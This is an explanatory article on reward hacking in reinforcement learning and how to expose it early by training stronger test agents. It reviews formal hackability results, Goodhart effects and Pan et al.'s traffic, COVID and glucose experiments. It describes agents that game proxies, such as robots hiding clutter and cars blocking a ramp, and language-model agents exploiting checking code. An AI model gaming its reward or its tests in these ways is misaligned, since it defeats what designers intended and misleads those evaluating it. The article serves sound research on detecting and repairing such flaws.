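# Making reinforcement learning agents more capable to expose reward hacking early

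## Testing a reward with an agent stronger than the planned one

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, tries out actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more of it. Designers write the reward and commonly check a new one by training a small agent on it for a short time. If nothing looks odd, they go on to a larger agent and a longer run. But the small agent may have behaved well only because it was too weak to find a loophole. Before training the agent they plan to use, designers can also train a more capable one on the same reward and look for the point where a higher score no longer serves the reward's purpose.

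### Reward hacking in a cleaning robot

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a home robot. Its designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, and writes a reward for reducing visible clutter. The robot can earn that reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

The trained robot's policy is the rule that turns what its camera picks up into movements; in a language model, the policy is the model itself. The proxy reward is the measurable score that training maximizes, here based on visible clutter. The true reward measures what the designer wants, here things in their right places, and is used only for evaluation (some papers call it the gold reward). Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that fail or harm the true objective. An exploit is a particular way of doing this, such as filling the nearest cabinet.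 As Google DeepMind (2020) argued about such cases, the cause is a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm won't fix the problem.

Proxies of this sort are usually reasonable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) notes that designers usually have some ordinary range of behaviour in mind and choose a score that tracks their goal within it. For example, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. Similarly, when people tidy a house in the usual way, less visible clutter goes with more things in their places. The correlation can break once training pushes the policy outside the range the designers had in mind.

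An agent may be too weak to exploit a flaw in its reward, so testing with it would not reveal the flaw. In a hypothetical tidying task, ten objects lie on the floor. The proxy reward counts the objects that the camera no longer detects lying about, and the true reward counts those in their right places. A robot with a crude gripper cannot open doors, so it can only clear an object by carrying it to the open shelf where it belongs. It shelves six objects in an hour, so its proxy and true rewards are both 6. A robot with a better gripper opens the nearest cabinet and sweeps in all ten objects, only one of which belongs there, so its proxy reward is 10 and its true reward is 1.

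Both robots had the same reward, but the stronger one had a wider range of possible behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, a and b, such that P(a) < P(b) while T(a) > T(b), where P and T are a policy's expected proxy and true reward. For the crude gripper, the two counts are always equal, so no such pair exists. Adding the cabinet policy creates one, because switching from the shelf policy to the cabinet policy raises P from 6 to 10 and lowers T from 6 to 1. A clean pilot run therefore gives little evidence about policies the pilot agent could not reach.

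*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed publications on autonomous driving, including eight whose authors disclosed how they had designed the reward. In all eight, they had adjusted it by trial and error until the algorithm learned a policy they found satisfactory. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) showed in experiments that a reward can become overfitted to the learning algorithm and settings used while designing it, and they saw the same overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards. Their result concerns changing the learner in general, not specifically to a stronger one, but it means that a reward that worked with one agent may fail with another.

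### Four ways of adding capability

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied four things about their agents in simulated control tasks, experiments that are history by now but whose list still organizes the subject. For the cleaning robot the four would look like this:

- network size: a larger neural network can store a more complicated rule, for instance one that treats each room differently;
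- action resolution, or how finely the agent can choose its actions: a gripper that moves in millimetres can work a cabinet latch, one that moves in steps of five centimetres cannot;
- observation fidelity, or how accurately and completely the agent observes its surroundings: a sharper camera shows which cabinets have room left;
- training steps: a longer run gives more chances to stumble on the cabinet and then to get good at using it.

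Action resolution, observation quality, network size and training length all affect optimization power, which Pan and colleagues define as the space of policies the agent can effectively search. Each affects it differently. Finer actions make new behaviour physically possible, and better observations let a policy react to differences it would otherwise miss. A larger network can represent more elaborate policies, and longer training lets the search cover more of the permitted space. The four share no unit, so nobody can say how many extra training steps equal a doubled network. Increasing one of them also does not guarantee a more capable agent. Pan and colleagues caution that larger networks do not always perform better, which is a reason to judge an agent's strength by its results rather than its parameter count.

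Information alone can make a large difference to whether an agent finds an exploit. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to pass automatic checks without doing the task. On one programming task, agents that could see the checking code successfully used an exploit twice. All 49 attempts without access to the code missed it, although the exploit did not strictly require that access.

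### The test, step by step

1. Fix the reward. The designer writes the proxy reward in the form intended for the real run, together with a measure of the true reward that plays no part in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately for this reason, since the policy optimizes the reward as implemented and not as imagined.

2. Vary one capability and hold the rest at the planned values. If network size and training length grow together, a fall in true reward has two possible causes. The levels should run from below the planned policy to well above it: the low ones reproduce the ordinary pilot run, and the high ones are the stronger test agents.

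3. Train several seeds at each level. A seed is the random starting point of a training run, and runs that differ only in their seed can end in quite different behaviour; Skalse and colleagues describe the results of deep reinforcement learning as often highly stochastic. Suppose one run in ten finds the exploit. A single run then misses it 90 percent of the time, five runs miss it 59 percent of the time and twenty runs 12 percent.

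4. Plot the proxy reward and the true reward against the capability. If both rise, the test has found nothing so far. If both fall, the likelier explanation is that training went badly. The pattern to look for is a true reward that falls while the proxy reward rises or holds steady. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) applies the same idea along a single training run: a language model of 1.5 billion parameters trains on competition mathematics, with the score of a learned grader as its reward, and the experimenters track both that score and the share of correct answers.

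5. Inspect the behaviour where the curves part. Somebody has to look at rollouts, complete attempts at the task, and find out what the agent is doing. Laidlaw and colleagues offer a criterion for calling it reward hacking: the true reward has dropped below that of the base policy, the ordinary behaviour for which the proxy was a good guide. By that standard a mediocre result is not yet a hack. Dharna and colleagues also separate agents that game the training signal from agents that break the intended limits of their environment, and the distinction matters here because a bug in the simulator calls for a different repair from a badly chosen score.

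6. Repair the reward or the environment. Most designers edit by hand, a process that Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, suspect is slow and dependent on expertise that many users lack. Their alternative compares attempts by the trained policy with attempts by a safe reference policy, asks which a person would prefer, and learns a correction added to the original reward. The method favours lowering the reward of the behaviour people reject over raising that of the behaviour they prefer.

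7. Repeat from the start with the repaired reward, at every level. Closing one loophole can make another the most profitable, and a clumsy repair can punish honest work.

Developers of language models now run similar loops. Zhong and colleagues alternate three agents, one that attacks a checking program, one that patches it, and one that attempts the task honestly to make sure that legitimate solutions still pass. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's developers used a dedicated agent to search their training environments for exploits before the main run. Each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses, and they continued until the agent found none in any environment. They kept auditing during training because a policy that is still changing may discover shortcuts that the screening missed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of rollouts, not counting any that the audits missed.

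In the test above, Xiaomi guided its searching agent with known exploits and had it look for more, whereas a stronger test agent gets only the reward. Directed search is a good way to find exploits, but training the stronger agent shows whether it would find them through ordinary pursuit of the reward.

### What the test takes for granted

The designer must be able to measure the true reward, at least during the test. Designers usually don't train on the true reward because measuring it that often would take too much work. A person can open every cabinet after fifty rollouts but not after five million. In a simulation, the experimenter can write down both rewards, and in programming, a second set of tests kept out of training can stand in for the true reward. Outside the laboratory, even a short test may be impossible, since Pan and colleagues note that in traffic control or epidemic policy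 the true reward may be observable only occasionally or never. If the measure is poor, the test can also miss reward hacking, because an exploit that raises both scores leaves no gap between the curves.

A stronger agent must also be available. For a small robot controller, that means a bigger network and some more computing time. A developer about to train its most capable model yet has no stronger one to use, and can only add training, attempts or information. Zhong and colleagues found that information makes up for part of the difference. They gave a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, access to the checking code and let it share repairs across tasks. The resulting repairs cut the success rate of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76 percent to 0 on KernelBench, which tests the writing of fast graphics-processor code, but only from 39 to 17 percent on 77 command-line tasks. *Scalable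 Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) states that such hardening is limited by the attacker's search ability and budget, so "robust" means only that a verifier has been hardened as far as that search went.

The test's most doubtful assumption is that the stronger agent's exploits resemble those the planned policy would find. An exploit may need a capability that the planned policy will never have. If the robot on sale has the crude gripper, the cabinet trick is a false alarm, at least until someone upgrades the hardware. A worse error is to miss a flaw that the planned policy would exploit. This can happen because a weak agent may cheat when it cannot do the task, while a stronger one does the task properly. Evidence from coding agents is mixed. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger models tended to hack less, but in the single environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization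 and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only above a certain model size. Keeping the stronger agent close to the planned policy, with the same learning algorithm and a moderate increase in capability, makes resemblance more plausible but narrows the range of exploits the test can reveal.

### Finding flaws, ranking rewards and forecasting

People run tests like these for three purposes, and a result that serves one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

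Showing that a reward has a flaw requires the least evidence. A single rollout in which the robot fills the wrong cabinet and collects full reward is proof, whichever agent found it. Zhong and colleagues showed in this way that 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks could be exploited. A failed attack doesn't prove that a task has no flaws, and when their attacker fails, they call the task robust only against "the current hacker". Finding a flaw also doesn't show that it harms training. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) makes no claim about how the flaws affect training, and cites a preregistered experiment on leaky tests in which the difference on held-out problems was 0.20 points.

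To rank rewards by risk, a developer puts several candidates through the same test and chooses the one that performs best. The absolute numbers can be wrong as long as the order is the same for the planned policy. But the order may not be the same. For example, one reward might lose a little true reward at twice the planned network size, while another loses nothing at that size but collapses at eight times. Which is safer depends on how large a network the developer plans to use eventually. Rewards can also be ranked without a stronger agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested, with 11 practitioners, whether a measure of agreement with a stakeholder's preferences helps them choose between reward functions.

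Forecasting means predicting when the planned policy itself will start to hack. This onset is the training step at which hacking passes a stated share of attempts, say 10 percent. If a stronger test agent starts hacking at step 2,000, the planned policy might start at step 20,000 or never. Estimating the planned policy's onset from the test agent's requires a rule relating capability to onset, and someone has to check that rule against planned policies whose onset is already known.

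## Why more optimization can lower the true reward, and do so suddenly

Suppose a weaker agent can follow any policy in a set S, and a stronger agent can follow any policy in a larger set L that contains S. Let P again be the expected proxy reward and T the expected true reward. The highest P in L is at least as high as the highest P in S, because the weaker agent's best policy is also in L. But training selects on P alone, so moving from S to L can raise the T of the selected policy, lower it or leave it unchanged.

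The best T available in L is also at least as high as in S, so a stronger agent that earns less true reward has not lost any ability. It could still serve the designer at least as well as the weaker agent did, but the reward it is trained on is higher for other behavior.

### A car that stops on the ramp

Pan and colleagues saw a policy in a traffic simulator block an on-ramp to raise the average speed. In an example with invented numbers, a policy controls one of 21 cars near where a ramp joins a highway. The designer wants short trips and uses the mean speed of all the cars as the proxy.

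If all 21 cars merge at 18 m/s, the mean speed is 18 m/s and a trip of 1,000 m takes 55.6 s. If the controlled car instead stops on the ramp, the other 20 no longer brake for it and drive at 20 m/s. While it waits, the proxy, mean speed, rises to (20 × 20 + 0)/21 = 19.0 m/s. The 20 moving cars finish in 50 s each. If the stopped car's trip takes 600 s, the mean trip time is (20 × 50 + 600)/21 = 76.2 s, 37 percent longer than when all the cars merge.

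The two scores diverge because a stopped car can lower the mean speed only by its own share, however long it waits, while every extra second of waiting adds to the mean trip time. As long as the stopped car completes its trip within about 167 s, holding it back improves both scores, so a designer who saw it wait for half a minute would have good reason to be pleased with the reward.

### Two routes to a sudden fall

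The true reward can fall suddenly when two strategies the agent already had swap ranks on the proxy. Suppose the controlled car can always either merge or stop, but a clumsy controller stops it so close to the lane that passing drivers slow down. As control improves, the car stops further back and the speed of the other 20 cars rises steadily from 18.5 to 20 m/s. Stopping overtakes merging on the proxy when their speed passes 18.9 m/s, since 20 × 18.9/21 = 18. At that point both strategies give a mean speed of 18 m/s, so the best proxy reward does not jump, but the mean trip time jumps from 55.6 s to 79.0 s. In general, if each strategy's proxy reward changes continuously as the agent improves, so does the higher of the two, but the strategies' true rewards need not be close when they swap ranks.

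The other way the true reward can drop suddenly is through a new strategy. Suppose the controller cannot hold the car still until an upgrade, after which it stops the car well clear of the lane. Both curves then jump, with the mean speed going from 18 to 19.0 m/s and the mean trip time from 55.6 to 76.2 s.

A weaker agent can reveal an exploit before a rank swap, because the exploit is already available and scores second. An experimenter could make the weak controller stop the car, compare the two scores and watch the gap in mean speed close from 0.4 m/s to zero as control improves. If the exploit is a new strategy that requires an ability the weaker agent lacks, the experimenter can't test it this way. Only an agent with that ability can show how much reward the strategy would earn, which is the best theoretical reason for training a stronger test agent.

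A small error in the reward can also cause a rank swap, even when the agent's abilities stay the same. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final goal. Reaching the final goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives a reward of even M/20 at the intermediate goal, staying there yields the highest average proxy reward, so the optimal policy for the proxy never moves on.

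### Which capabilities enlarge the set

The argument so far depends on the stronger agent being able to use every policy the weaker one can. Pan and colleagues varied four capabilities, and not all of them guarantee this.

Finer observations never lower the best proxy reward an agent can achieve, provided the agent can reconstruct the old observation from the new one, because a policy can ignore the extra detail. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a version of this for predicting a yes-or-no outcome: a more informative signal never lowers the best expected payoff in any decision problem. Suppose a gap in traffic is open half the time. Driving into the lane scores 1 if the gap is open and −1 if it is closed, and waiting scores 0. An agent that can't see the gap averages 0 whatever it does, while one that can see it drives only when the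 gap is open and averages half a point. The guarantee covers only the payoff the agent maximizes, which here is the proxy reward, so it doesn't extend to the true reward. It also doesn't apply to a sharper camera that points somewhere else, because the agent can't reconstruct the old view.

Finer actions enlarge the agent's set of choices only if they include all the old actions. Pan and colleagues coarsened a traffic policy's actions by rounding each to the nearest multiple of a step size. Suppose an exploit requires an action between 0.30 and 0.34. An agent with steps of 0.16 can choose 0.32, but with steps of 0.12 its nearest choices are 0.24 and 0.36, so the exploit would disappear as the actions became finer. Halving the step avoids this problem because every multiple of 0.16 is also a multiple of 0.08. If the car responds to the average of many quick actions, the agent with steps of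 0.12 may still reach the exploit by choosing 0.36 twice for every 0.24.

A larger network can usually reproduce a smaller one of the same design by setting the surplus connections to zero, so it can represent a larger set of policies, but training may not find the best of them. Longer training doesn't enlarge this set, and even the proxy reward may fall during the extra steps, unless the developer keeps the best policy so far instead of the last one.

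Better optimization can matter as much as new abilities. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. After researchers had studied it for years, improved optimization produced a cartwheeling gait that outscored earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator. The cartwheel had always been possible, since the robot's joints had not changed.

### How many proxies are hackable

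The nested-set argument allows for a fall in the true reward, but doesn't establish how often proxies make one possible. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy and a true reward are unhackable, meaning that no switch between policies raises one reward while lowering the other.

In their example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. Leaving something out of the reward is sometimes safe. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as comparing all eight combinations of rooms shows. But a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

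The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random what to clean. Cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, although neither reward function has changed.

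Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Their first theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that one's. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all the policies the same way. The set of all stochastic policies qualifies, so almost every proxy is hackable on it. Restricting the set to policies with near-optimal proxy reward doesn't help, because the smaller set also contains an open set.

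The proof uses visit counts, which are how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so every reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of visit counts. Unless two reward functions point the same way, some small change in the counts raises one expected reward and lowers the other, and an open set has room for that change. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the condition with gradients and extends it from wrong rewards to wrong models of the environment, where a policy that does well in simulation does badly in reality.

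Unhackable proxies are easier to find for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. By Skalse and colleagues' second theorem, any true reward on a finite set has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They construct this proxy by gradually rotating the true reward's direction and stopping when two policies become equal in value, just before their order would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, the visit counts always lie on one line. A proxy is then equivalent to the true reward if it keeps the policies' order, hackable if it reverses the order, and constant if it values them equally.

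Both theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They apply less directly to a trained network than they seem to, because a network usually has far fewer parameters than the space of all policies has dimensions, so the set of policies it can represent contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite policy set without an open subset that allows an unhackable proxy and another that doesn't, but they leave the general question open. The theorem for finite policy sets is also of little help to a designer, because it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that the designer's own proxy is unhackable.

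A proxy can be hackable without being hacked in training. The definition ignores how likely training is to find the two policies and how much true reward falls when the agent switches from one to the other. It also counts cases where the proxy undervalues an exceptionally good policy. Skalse and colleagues observe that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so a proxy that ignores climate change does little harm in that task. Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter criterion, that true reward falls below the base policy's, which is closer to what a test with a stronger agent measures.

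### When the reward leaves out part of the goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the world as a set of attributes that compete for limited resources. A person wants every attribute to be higher, but the proxy includes only some of them. Lowering an omitted attribute frees resources to raise the included ones, so if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

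One of their examples is a recommendation feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility, which is the true reward here, is the sum of all four, while the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only. Limited attention caps the sum of the four attributes' squares at 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, utility rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The optimizer continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are at 0, which lowers utility to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

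This fall is gradual because the optimizer keeps pushing one strategy further and never switches to another. If a weak optimizer stalled with all four attributes near 5, the proxy would look excellent.

In the example, the loss stops when the omitted attributes reach 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit, so that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. First, for every utility level, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some technical conditions, are enough to satisfy the first condition.

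The theorem also assumes that the optimizer reaches the highest possible proxy value or raises the proxy without limit, whereas real training stops well before that. The model contains no policies, networks or learning, and gives no general formula for when utility starts to fall. It also assumes that every omitted attribute can be traded for a rewarded one, so it doesn't cover cases where an omitted attribute improves whenever a rewarded one does.

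Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. The agent can hold the omitted attributes constant, if it can identify them, or a person can keep changing the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. Changing the proxy works only if the agent alters the world slowly enough for people to react, so a faster optimizer needs more frequent corrections.

### Where the true reward turns down

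Goodhart's law is the informal rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, again using visit counts. In a finite task, the visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose actions at random. Training moves through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest until it hits a face, where it has to turn and move along the face.

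A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the proxy be P = y and the true reward be T = y − x, so that their directions are 45 degrees apart. The permitted region lies below the line y = 4 + x/2 and ends on the right at x = 4. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves straight up until it reaches the line at (0, 4), where P and T are both 4. From there, training can increase P only by moving along the line to its end at (4, 6), where P is 6 and T has fallen to 2.

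The true reward would not have fallen if it had been closer to the proxy. For example, if T were y − x/4, which is 14 degrees from P, it would have risen from 4 to 5 along the same stretch of roof. Karwowski and colleagues show that T can fall along a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to that face. As training proceeds, the policy reaches faces that are closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so the proxy gains less per unit of movement and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

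Along such a path, T bends at the wall and then declines steadily. A real jump appears when one compares end points. The best policy for a proxy sits at a corner. When the proxy's direction turns past a critical angle, two corners swap rank and the best policy moves from one to the other, which may be far away.

Their 2023 experiments used small artificial worlds such as grids, with randomly drawn rewards and exact planning instead of neural networks, so they provide little evidence about present-day systems. They do show that the fall is far from inevitable, since the true reward rose and then dropped in only 19.3 percent of the experiments. This isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail, because designers don't draw their proxies at random.

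The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. The developer sets an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below the sine of that bound times the length of the proxy's direction. In the drawing, P gains 1 per unit on the way up and 0.45 along the roof, so training stops at the roof if the bound is 45 degrees (sine 0.71) but continues if it is 14 degrees (sine 0.24). The rule prevented a drop in true reward in every experiment. However, because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the bound might fall, it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. If the bound is too small, the rule can fail to protect the true reward at all.

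The explanation is also harder to apply to neural networks. Exact steepest ascent takes too much computation in all but small tasks, so the explanation relies on an expectation that ordinary training follows roughly the same path. But training adjusts a network's parameters rather than its visit counts, so a small update can move it a long way through the solid.

### Noise and the other kinds of Goodhart effect

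Optimizing some imperfect proxies doesn't lower the true reward. The mildest case is a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent random noise. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this the regressional kind in their list of four Goodhart effects. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out its consequences when the true reward follows a normal distribution and the noise is either normal too or confined to a narrow range. For normal noise, the expected gain in true reward is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by Var(T)/(Var(T) + Var(noise)), where T is the true reward and Var is the variance. The expected true reward therefore keeps rising as the proxy rises, but more slowly, at half the rate if the two variances are equal.

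The expected true reward rises more and more slowly with effort, however. In best-of-n, we draw n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. If the true reward and the noise both have a variance of 1, the expected true reward is 1.09 above average for n = 10, 1.77 for n = 100 and 2.29 for n = 1,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a related limit in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. When the true rewards of the answers are independent and normally distributed, the gain is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from its starting policy. Quadrupling the divergence therefore only doubles the limit on the gain. The number of human comparisons used to build the proxy sets a second limit, beyond which more divergence adds nothing.

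Gao and colleagues nevertheless measured true rewards that rose and then fell, and concluded that either the noise was less well behaved or another kind of Goodhart effect was present. A small change to the example shows how much the shape of the noise matters. Suppose the proxy is exact except that one answer in a thousand, good or bad, mistakenly receives 100 extra points. These rare, large errors behave much like exploits, because more search is more likely to find them. Best-of-10 rarely includes such an answer and gains 1.52 in true reward, and best-of-100 gains 2.27. Best-of-1,000 usually includes one and picks it, so the gain drops to 1.37.

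Even then, the chosen answer is on average no worse than one drawn at random. This is true of best-of-n with any noise that is independent of quality, because a better answer is always at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one. The true reward can fall below that of the ordinary policy only if the proxy's errors depend on what the agent does.

The other three effects on Manheim and Garrabrant's list have this property. In the extremal kind, optimization moves outside the range where the proxy was reliable. For example, mean speed tracks trip time while all the cars keep moving, but fails once one of them stands still. In the causal kind, the agent changes the proxy without changing what normally produces it, as the cleaning robot does when it clears the floor by moving the mess into the nearest cabinet. In the adversarial kind, someone with a different aim manipulates the measure, like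 a driver who knows where the speed sensors are and speeds up only when passing them.

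## Simulated control tasks: larger networks

By 2022 researchers had collected many examples of reward hacking but, as Pan and colleagues noted, had done little systematic work on when it occurs. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained networks of different sizes on each. With larger networks, the true reward fell on five of the nine proxies, sharply on four of them. The networks were tiny compared with those in current AI systems, but researchers still use most of these tasks to study reward hacking.

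### The four environments

The traffic environment runs on Flow, an extension of the traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely accepted approximation of human driving in which cars go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. The policy drives the remaining cars. It sets each car's acceleration based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly in front and behind. The two road layouts are a highway with an on-ramp and a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The bottleneck has 1 to 4 policy-controlled cars among 10 to 20 human-like ones.

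The COVID environment simulates an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Social distancing rules have five levels of strictness. Each simulated day, the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and then raises, lowers or keeps the current level. Stricter rules protect public health but hurt the economy.

In the glucose environment, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, who eats meals and wears a noisy glucose sensor. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each, and sets the next dose. In the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, one rollout lasts 5,760 steps, or 20 days.

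Riverraid is an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and earns points by destroying enemies. The policy receives raw pixels and has 18 actions for moving the plane and shooting.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative weights. For example, a designer may want short commutes and, to save fuel, gentle acceleration, but penalize acceleration too little. An ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as measuring congestion by low average speed instead of long commutes. A proxy with the wrong scope measures only part of the area or period that matters. For instance, a city that monitors speed only on highways may push its congestion onto local streets.

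The table gives all nine pairs and what happened to the true reward as the networks grew.

| Environment | Kind of flaw | True reward favours | Proxy reward | True reward fell | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Short commutes, few lane changes | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
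| Traffic | Ontological | Short commutes, little acceleration | Uses mean velocity instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Short commutes, little acceleration | Measures velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Low health, economic and political cost | Penalizes health cost too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Low health, economic and political cost | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
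| Riverraid | Misweighting | Points scored with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Game score | Rewards survival and penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues describe the glucose objective as low health risk in their summary, but in their analysis they use health risk as the proxy reward and cost as the true reward, as in the table above.

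The true reward fell for three of the four ontological proxies, the only scope proxy, and one of the four misweighted proxies. Misweighting may be less dangerous because the proxy still includes some reward for everything the designer wants. But four or fewer proxies of each kind are too few to establish this. The choice of environment also matters, since three of the four phase transitions come from the traffic simulator.

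### How Pan and colleagues varied network size

Pan and colleagues trained the traffic and COVID policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each policy update small. For glucose they used soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for varied actions, and for Riverraid they used IMPALA, which trains one learner on experience from many copies of the game. All three train an actor (the policy) and a critic, which estimates future reward to guide the actor's updates.

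Pan and colleagues changed the width and depth of the actor and the critic, keeping the two networks the same size. The number of parameters grew by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Where published code existed for an environment, they kept its other settings except the learning rate. They don't report how many seeds they trained at each size.

One of the smallest networks had a single hidden layer of four units. Pan and colleagues chose this policy as an example of acceptable behaviour on the on-ramp task with mean velocity as the proxy. With the 50 inputs and 10 outputs that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list for the traffic task, it would have about 250 parameters.

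Because the critic grew along with the actor, the experiment can't separate their effects. A larger actor can represent a more complicated rule, and a larger critic may help an actor of any size learn more from the same experience, so either could lead the agent to an exploit.

In the table, "fell" means that larger networks earned less true reward than smaller ones. Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter criterion, which requires the true reward to be lower than the base policy's.

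### Cars that never merge

In the on-ramp task with mean velocity as the proxy, smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks learned to stop their cars so that they never merged. As in the previous section's worked example, this raised the mean velocity but made the mean commute much longer. At the network size where the behaviour changed, the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward fell quickly.

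Laidlaw and colleagues, who later trained policies on the same proxy, add that a stopped car also blocks the cars behind it, and that the commute time keeps growing while they all wait. The size of the loss therefore depends partly on how long a rollout lasts. Pan and colleagues used 270-step traffic rollouts to compare individual policies.

Stopping on a ramp doesn't seem to require a complicated rule, so the small networks may well have been able to represent it. Perhaps they never tried it during training, or perhaps they did but stopped the cars so clumsily that merging earned more, in which case the fall was a rank swap. Making a small network's cars stop and comparing the proxy reward with what merging earns could distinguish these explanations, but Pan and colleagues don't report that test.

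### Early COVID restrictions

The COVID proxy that led to a phase transition includes health and the economy but omits the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier in an outbreak than smaller ones did, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They therefore did well on both of the proxy's goals. They lost true reward because they imposed strict rules while few people were visibly ill, which Pan and colleagues argue may cause public unrest.

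Whether this is a failure depends on how much political cost should count. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give the weights for their version of the task. Their proxy gives infections a weight of 10, keeping restrictions low 0.1 and changing them smoothly 0.01. Their true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10. If that weight were zero, the proxy and the true reward would be identical, and the policy with the higher proxy reward would be the better one. The traffic result is easier to accept as a failure, since hardly anyone wants a car to wait on a ramp forever.

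Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a cruder policy for a proxy reward with the same omission. It keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger networks kept the average level of restrictions down. The same omission can therefore lead to different exploits in different training set-ups, and a designer who has found one exploit may not have found the one the planned policy will use.

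### Costlier insulin

In the glucose task, the proxy is a medical measure of the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward favors the lowest expected cost of insulin and hospital visits, as a patient with little money would. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, which made the larger network's treatment more expensive overall. They found no phase transition in this task.

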